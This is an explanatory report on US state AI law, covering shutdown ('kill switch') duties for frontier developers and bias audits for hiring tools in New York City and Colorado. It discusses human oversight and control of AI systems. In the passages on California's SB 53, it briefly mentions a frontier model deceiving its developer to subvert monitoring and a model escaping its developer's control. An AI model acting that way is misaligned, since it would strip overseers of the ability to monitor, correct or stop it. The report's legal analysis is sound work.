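# Kill-switch and bias-audit requirements in US state AI law, and what they mean for developers of the most powerful models

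## What the two requirements are and whom they bind

Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence, and US states and cities have written their own rules. Two requirements recur in those rules and in related bills. The first is that a company must keep a way to shut down an AI system, often called a "kill switch". The second is that a company must test an AI tool for discrimination, usually through a bias audit, in which an outside party checks whether the tool's outcomes differ between groups such as men and women. Shutdown proposals are mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability (frontier models). Bias-audit laws mainly cover deployers, the businesses and agencies that use AI to make or support decisions about people.

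By December 2026, no state had enacted a kill-switch requirement for frontier models. New York City requires bias audits for hiring tools, while Colorado has cut back a broader law against AI discrimination.

Two surveys support the statement about shutdown. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including the main AI statutes of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Utah, and found no duty in any state's law to stop a frontier model. His table omits Illinois, but *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes it and reports that none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a kill-switch requirement.

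California has since revived the idea. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a shutoff, though the order does not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would let a state agency suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). AB 1 is not yet law, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026).

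### What "kill switch" covers

The term "kill switch" covers three obligations. The most basic is to maintain a shutdown capability, which is the technical and organisational means to stop a model's training or operation. This requires working controls over the servers and staff with the access and authority to use them at any hour. A developer may also have to state in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down, so that outsiders can check whether it does what it said. Finally, it may have to obey an official who orders a shutdown. The official's legal power to give that order is called shutdown authority, and it lets the official, rather than the company, make the decision.

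Legislators have combined these differently. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the capability and the advance statement, but it gave no official the power to order a running model stopped. Perez traces the first American proposal of that power to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which pairs the capability with shutdown authority and omits the advance statement. A company would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of those steps after determining that an incident of a defined kind had occurred. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day for breaching the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for breaching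 its emergency-order provisions.

The distinction matters in practice because a company can have a switch and not use it. Perez coded 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those, someone had a means of stopping it and did not use it. In another 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to compel its use, and in the remaining 126 the technology itself was missing. Perez used two language models for most of the coding, and he warns that the count of 506 depends heavily on how he classed deepfakes and similar content. Among agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, the technology was missing more often than the authority, in 30 cases compared with five. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about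 frontier models.

A duty to report incidents is a separate kind of requirement. California's SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed in 2025, imposes this duty when, for example, a frontier model deceives its developer, outside any test, to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not require it to stop the model in the meantime.

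### Narrower duties in California and Montana

California has enacted one rule that resembles a kill-switch requirement. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system. Perez points out that it keeps running wherever else the company licenses it.

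Montana came closer to a real shutdown duty but dropped it. Its 2025 bill on AI in critical infrastructure originally required a deployer to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* records the amendment that removed this requirement. The original text (Montana Legislature, 2025) also required deployers to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it each year.

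The surviving requirement is a paperwork duty. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or a standard that the statute cites as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework recommends mechanisms for deactivating a misbehaving system, so the policy may include a shutdown plan as a result. But a deployer that considers the recommendation and declines it has arguably complied.

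The rule's reach is also uncertain. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies it to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Other states use that phrase for decisions about things such as jobs, loans, homes, insurance and medical care. The Montana act doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether opening a valve at a water plant counts. The act sets no penalty for a missing policy. Its main purpose is to limit regulation. It requires any state restriction on the lawful private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test that a future shutdown order in Montana might well have to pass.

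### The developer, the vendor and the employer

A hypothetical example shows who bears each duty. A frontier developer trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software vendor buys that access and builds a hiring tool that scores each application from 0 to 100. A hospital group buys the tool and interviews everyone who scores above 70.

A bias-audit law applies first to the hospital group, because it deployed the tool, chose the cut-off and holds the records of who applied and who got an interview. The vendor is involved largely through its contract with the hospital group, which cannot see inside the tool and will want test results and help with the audit. The vendor may in turn question the frontier developer, which receives text requests and generally does not know the applicants' sex or race, or who got the job. Bias duties therefore reach the developer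 through two contracts, as a demand from its customer. Recent statutes follow this pattern. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reports that Colorado's narrowed law binds companies that deploy AI in areas such as employment, housing and banking, and that a Connecticut law binds employers. He adds that state lawmakers have stepped back from attempts to hold developers accountable for bias.

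A shutdown duty starts with the developer, which controls the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and usually the servers on which the model runs. If the developer stops the model, the vendor's tool returns no more scores and the hospital group's recruitment stalls, but rejections already sent are not reversed. The hospital group can stop using the tool at any time, but the model keeps running for every other customer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar disclosure law, bind only the model developer. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would also have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power and on auditors.

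In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, so the company that deploys it is the developer. In bias law, the deployer is the user of the finished tool, here the hospital group. This report uses "deployer" in the bias-law sense throughout.

### Bias audits, impact assessments and safety audits

A bias audit produces numbers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the hospital group, and the tool puts 100 of the men and 70 of the women above the cut-off. The selection rates are 50% and 35%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

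impact ratio for women = 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The calculation does not depend on intent, and neither does the legal concept behind it, disparate impact, which is a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. A low ratio helps identify practices to examine, but it does not settle whether they are unlawful, since the employer may be able to justify the criterion.

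An impact assessment is a written review of a system's risks, often prepared by the company itself. It describes what the system is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and what safeguards exist. A thorough assessment may include selection rates, but even a long one may not. Colorado included such assessments in its 2024 law, but the 2026 revision shifted the emphasis to telling people when AI influences a decision about them.

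A safety audit concerns catastrophic risk rather than bias. Several states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit that risk. Only Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer complies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

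These audits address harms that hardly overlap with discrimination. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the statute lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A developer could pass a safety audit against that standard every year while the hospital group's tool kept turning women away.

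### The compute and revenue thresholds

State frontier laws identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with a total of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of one data-centre AI chip, would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 of them at full speed would need about four months. CSIS traces the use of a high compute threshold in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

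The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run meant to cross the threshold. But the definition depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. Under that wording, the vendor in the example stays outside the law even if it fine-tunes the model it buys, because its own share of the computation is tiny.

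Revenue then separates large frontier developers from the rest. SB 53 defines them as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois uses the same revenue figure in its act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Connecticut has borrowed both the compute and revenue thresholds for its whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

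The federal AI Kill Switch Act would measure size differently. It covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices, and companies with at least $500 million in revenue from that technology. A conglomerate that earned $50 billion in total but only $300 million from AI would fall outside the House bill, but it would be a large frontier developer in California if its model crossed the compute threshold. The bill also covers companies that operate a system incorporating someone else's model and offer that technology to third parties, so a vendor that earned enough from it could have a shutdown duty.

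Compute and revenue are proxies for danger, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Bias-audit laws don't use a compute threshold. They apply based on the decision a tool supports, so even a simple statistical model that ranks job applicants can be covered.

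### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state rule is displaced if Congress has expressly overridden it or a court finds that it conflicts with federal law. A president's executive order that merely objects to state AI laws does not displace them.

How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on how Congress writes it. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bars job discrimination by race, sex and other traits, but states can protect additional groups or add duties for employers. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would impose a ceiling. Newsweek reports that, for three years after enactment, it would preempt state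 and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That would clearly cover a state shutdown duty on frontier developers. A city's rule that employers must audit their hiring tools looks much less likely to be preempted, because it regulates the use of AI.

States can also choose to defer to federal rules. Montana accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements as compliance with its infrastructure rule. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own, and developers may then follow the federal rules instead.

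## 2021 to 2025: New York City's bias audit for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays and two rounds of public comment on the department's draft rules.

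Reports of faulty hiring software helped prompt the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how a journalist tested an interview app by answering only in German and received 6 out of 9 for English competency. A bias audit wouldn't necessarily catch that fault, because it compares results between groups and doesn't check whether anyone's score is right.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

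New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The city's 2023 rules limit this to tools for which a computer chose at least some of the inputs and decided how much each one counts. The law therefore seems to exclude a hand-written filter that rejects nurses without a licence. It covers a model that learned from past hires and, on the same reading, a large language model that ranks applications.

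Whether an employer needs an audit also depends on how much weight it gives the output. It needs one only if it relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The hospital group in the earlier example interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it relies on the output alone and needs an audit. If it instead counted the score for 30% of a total, with 35% for years of experience and 35% for a manager's reading of the application, it would not need one, even if the software and its effect on women were the same.

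DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, explains which jobs and uses the law covers. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to such an office. The law covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so an employer can use an unaudited tool to search a database of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

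The duty falls on employers and employment agencies. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, but DCWP does not hold the vendor responsible if no audit exists. The law also does not bind the developer of a language model used in the vendor's tool, whereas Colorado's original 2024 act placed duties on developers as well.

### The auditor, the data and the notices

Almost anyone can be an auditor, as the city does not license auditors or approve them in advance. The rules do disqualify people who helped to build, sell or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial stake in either.

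An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use on applicants. Several employers can pool their records. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. The rules set no minimum share, however, and the other employers may have been hiring for quite different jobs. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' records.

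If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has neither defined statistical significance for this purpose nor set standards for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. The agency forbids guessing applicants' race or sex from other information such as their names, so employers depend on what applicants choose to disclose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

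The employer must post the summary on the jobs section of its website, or link to it there, and keep it up for six months after last using the tool. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. For each group, it also gives the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. The employer must separately disclose when it began using the tool, but it does not have to send the city a copy of anything.

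Employers must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool and of the qualifications it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough, so an employer that posted one last year can apply the tool to a new vacancy at once. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. Under the rules, the employer can refuse to provide an alternative unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision in describing it as a right to opt out.

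Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Missing notices are also separate violations and could add to that total.

### How the audit measures bias

The calculation depends on what the tool does. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor computes a selection rate for each group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor computes a scoring rate:

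selection rate = group members who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

scoring rate = group members who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all group members in the sample

The auditor then calculates impact ratios from whichever rate applies.

The scoring rate avoids the need to know each employer's cut-off, but it can understate the disparity the cut-off creates. In the hospital example, women's impact ratio at the cut-off of 70 was 0.70, meaning that their chance of an interview was 0.70 times men's. Suppose that 108 of the 200 men and 92 of the 200 women scored above the sample's median, which is a little below 70. The scoring rates are then 54% and 46%, and the impact ratio is 0.85. Because the tool produces scores, the rules require the hospital group to publish the 0.85 ratio.

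The auditor repeats the calculation for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate figures. In a sample audit in the city's rules, women have a ratio of 0.98, Native Americans overall have 0.85, and Native American women have 0.79.

That last figure is based on 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unstable, the rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women make up about 0.7% of the applicants in the city's sample, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8. The summary would still have to justify the omission and state the group's size and selection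 rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

### The four-fifths rule and sample size

The 0.8 figure comes from federal guidelines on job discrimination. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

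One weakness of the rule is that it takes no account of the number of applicants. Suppose that 400 men and 300 women apply, and that 120 men and 60 women advance. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A two-proportion test shows how easily chance could have produced the gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that such a difference would typically vary if men and women really had the same chance of advancing:

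z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall selection rate, 180 ÷ 700, or 0.257. The difference between the rates is 0.10 and the denominator is 0.0334, so z is about 3.0. If men and women had equal chances of selection, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. Statisticians conventionally treat a z above 1.96 as significant.

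With a tenth of the applicants, the impact ratio stays the same but z falls to about 0.95, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three. In a very large pool, z rises instead, as the last row of the table shows.

| Applicants | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men, 300 women | 120 (30%) | 60 (20%) | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 40 men, 30 women | 12 (30%) | 6 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.95 |
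| 40,000 men, 30,000 women | 12,000 (30%) | 8,550 (28.5%) | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The gap in the last row is small but almost certainly real, and it would pass the four-fifths rule. The city's rules do not require auditors to report z or any similar measure, so readers have to calculate it from the published counts.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, whether four-fifths or any other figure. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In another of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published those figures and kept using the tool would comply with Local Law 144, but the figures would be useful evidence for anyone suing it for discrimination.

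### What employers published

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for anything the students had missed, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

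An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't carry enough weight to count, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply.

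The sample overrepresented employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work. The method also missed notices that employers send only after a person applies. Neither limitation explains the low number of audits, since the law requires audits to be public.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Selective publication is a likely reason. Wright and colleagues summarise interviews from *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, in which people in the audit industry estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not establish why.

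In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection, with every audit they could find up to November 2024. It contained 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Small groups will produce some low ratios by chance, so the figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

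Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those the auditor could count. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group and assuming first that the tool had rejected them all, then that it had selected them all.

The city's own sample audit shows how wide the resulting range can be. It reports that the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640 and the ratio would drop to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, Black applicants would be selected at 1.27 times the rate of white applicants. Across the real audits, under the harshest assumption, 70% of the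 ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show little difference between groups however biased the real tool is. The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers, probably because the employers had pooled their data, so a reader could not tell how any one employer treated its applicants.

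### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. This was likely to work poorly because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were unaware of any enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. No tribunal has ruled on these findings, but the size of the gap suggests that the city's checks were superficial. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the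 city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because they would let the city test an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI conducts these bias audits, so it benefits if employers follow that advice.

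The agency gained money and a more aggressive leader in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law firm alert, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October newspaper report, describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws. Both suggest that the agency has the capacity and intent to enforce the law, but they do not show that employers have begun to pay fines under Local Law 144.

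It is also uncertain how far the city can pursue employers that publish nothing. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale, describing the agency's powers more generally, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. This matters because reading published audits more closely will reach only the minority of employers that posted one.

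### The case for the law, the objections and the cost

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produced evidence, because the dataset of 116 audits exists as a result of employers being required to publish. The impact ratio is also practical, since an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have been good employees. There is also a case for not setting a pass mark. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the tool in the second row of the table would fail even though its gap may well be due to chance, while the tool in the third row would pass even though its gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

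Because the law sets no pass mark, it depends on other people to act on the results, yet it gives employers a reason to withhold them. Publishing a low ratio could prompt a lawsuit or a federal investigation, either of which could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that not publishing is safer. No federal rule protects an employer from liability for figures it discloses under a local law.

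Employers' lawyers objected from the start that the law was too broad. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, predicted that it would make a wide range of tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. They wrote before the city adopted its rules, and the test of how much weight a tool carries has since given employers an easy way to avoid the law. The more persuasive complaint now is that the law is too narrow. It doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, which Groves and colleagues attribute partly to industry lobbying. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that rejected all older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for age bias.

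Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, support the law but want it to require more. They particularly object to the 2% rule. In their table of 2020 census figures, six of the fourteen combinations of sex and race each make up less than 2% of the city's population, and the six total about 253,000 people. If a pool of applicants mirrored the city, an auditor could leave out the impact ratios of all six. They also want audits to use only data from the past year and from hiring relevant to New York. They overstate the current flexibility when they claim that companies can use any dataset, since the rules restrict test data, but the rules do allow old records and records from other cities.

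Auditors work largely from data supplied by their clients, who could mislead them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's most useful proposal is for regulators to pick a small share of audited tools at random and run them again alongside the developer and the auditor. That would cost the city far less than checking every tool, and it would give employers and vendors a reason to be careful with all of them.

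Reliable figures on the price of an audit are hard to find. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells auditing software, and they advertise it as costing "a fraction" of a manual audit without giving either price. Once the records are in order, a spreadsheet can calculate every ratio in a few minutes. The expense probably comes from collecting data on applicants' race and sex, matching it to the tool's outputs, extracting records from the vendor and paying lawyers to review the results before publication. A pooled audit spreads much of that expense across a vendor's customers, which makes it attractive to a small employer, but the employer may learn very little about its own hiring.

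## 2024 to 2026: Colorado's anti-discrimination law and its repeal

New York City's law lets an employer keep using a tool after a bad audit, and it places no duty on the company that built the tool. Colorado tried to close both gaps with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring and seven other fields, including lending, housing, insurance and medical care. The law never took effect. In May 2026, after a federal lawsuit and two years of attempts to revise it, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law about notices, documentation and human review.

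Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah, 2024).

### What the 2024 law would have required

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, and "unlawful" tied it to existing discrimination law.

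The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted with the decision and could change the result. This threshold was much lower than New York City's. If the tool's score made up only 30% of an applicant's total at the hospital group in the earlier example, the city would not require an audit, but Colorado's law would still have applied.

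As the hiring tool's developer, the vendor would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination from the tool's intended and contracted uses. It would have had to give the hospital group a summary of the training data, a description of the tool's known limitations, instructions for monitoring the tool, and an explanation of how the vendor had evaluated it for discrimination before the sale. It would also have had to publish a statement on how it managed these risks. If the vendor's own testing showed that the tool had probably caused discrimination, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the vendor would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every known customer.

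How the law applied to frontier developers was less clear. It exempted chatbots whose usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but the exemption no longer applied if the chatbot in practice became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A developer could therefore lose the exemption because of how a customer used its chatbot. However, the developer's duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, so it had a good defence against responsibility for a use it had never agreed to.

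The hospital group would have had the most work. The law required it to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework such as NIST's. It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool, and to check annually that the tool was not discriminating. It also had to tell applicants about the tool before the decision, and to give those it rejected the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

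The law did not require companies to get an independent audit or calculate any particular statistic. A company that followed the prescribed steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence. The law's effect would have depended largely on how often the attorney general tried to do so.

### xAI's First Amendment and vagueness arguments

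Legislators could not agree on how to revise the law. They agreed only to postpone its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims in the suit.

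The free-speech claims rest on the premise that developing an AI model is expressive activity, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports. If so, requiring a developer to remove discriminatory tendencies from a model means requiring it to change what it expresses. xAI said the law would force it to make Grok reflect Colorado's views on diversity instead of being objective, according to the radio station KYGO. Jenner & Block also lists the arguments that the law compels speech and that it burdens users' speech.

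xAI also alleged that the law favours one viewpoint. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination left out the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". As Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* recounts, xAI called this a form of differential treatment that the state prefers.

The argument is stronger for Grok's essays than for a hiring score. The law's anti-discrimination duties applied where a system helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home, and answering a user's question about racial justice decides none of those. When an employer rejects someone because of a score, the state can argue that it is regulating the rejection, much as it would if a manager had given the advice. But a general-purpose model uses the same weights for essays and scores, so retraining it to score applicants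 more evenly could also change its other answers. xAI could have avoided some of that problem by refusing to sell Grok for decisions like hiring, or by leaving the vendor to correct the finished tool.

The vagueness claim was that the law did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", and that this invited arbitrary enforcement by the attorney general, the only official who could enforce it. The law defined the first two terms at length, though a company might still struggle to tell which discriminatory effects were unlawful. It did not define "historical discrimination", but that term appeared only in the diversity exception, so most companies could have complied without knowing exactly what it meant.

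The complaint also objected to the law's reach beyond Colorado, describing "onerous, nationwide requirements", according to KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station. The law protected only Colorado residents, but keeping a separate version for one state would be costly for a developer that serves one model to the whole country.

### The federal intervention and the order of 27 April

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, four months after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

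The government relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In its press release, the Justice Department objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact based on traits such as race and sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The first objection is persuasive only if preventing disparate impact means treating people differently by race or sex, which depends on the method. Suppose the hospital group's tool deducts points for gaps in employment, lowering many women's scores. The vendor could test whether such gaps predict poor performance and, if they don't, stop deducting points for them. It would have looked at sex to find the problem, but it would apply the same rule to every applicant. If the vendor instead added five points to every woman's score, a man and a woman with identical records would get different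 results. SB 24-205 did not require that method, although a company worried about disparities in its figures might have been tempted to use it.

The diversity exception was more open to legal challenge because it excused differential treatment for a stated racial or social purpose. But it protected companies only from liability under SB 24-205, and other civil rights laws still applied in full.

Colorado did not argue these points in the weeks after the complaint. Reuters reported that the attorney general's office declined to comment on the intervention. Weiser then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, on the grounds that legislators might soon replace the law. The state could have cited the text of SB 24-205, which limited the definition to unlawful discrimination and disclaimed any obligation that adversely affected free-speech rights under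 the First Amendment. The disclaimer might not have helped much, since it left companies to work out which duties still applied.

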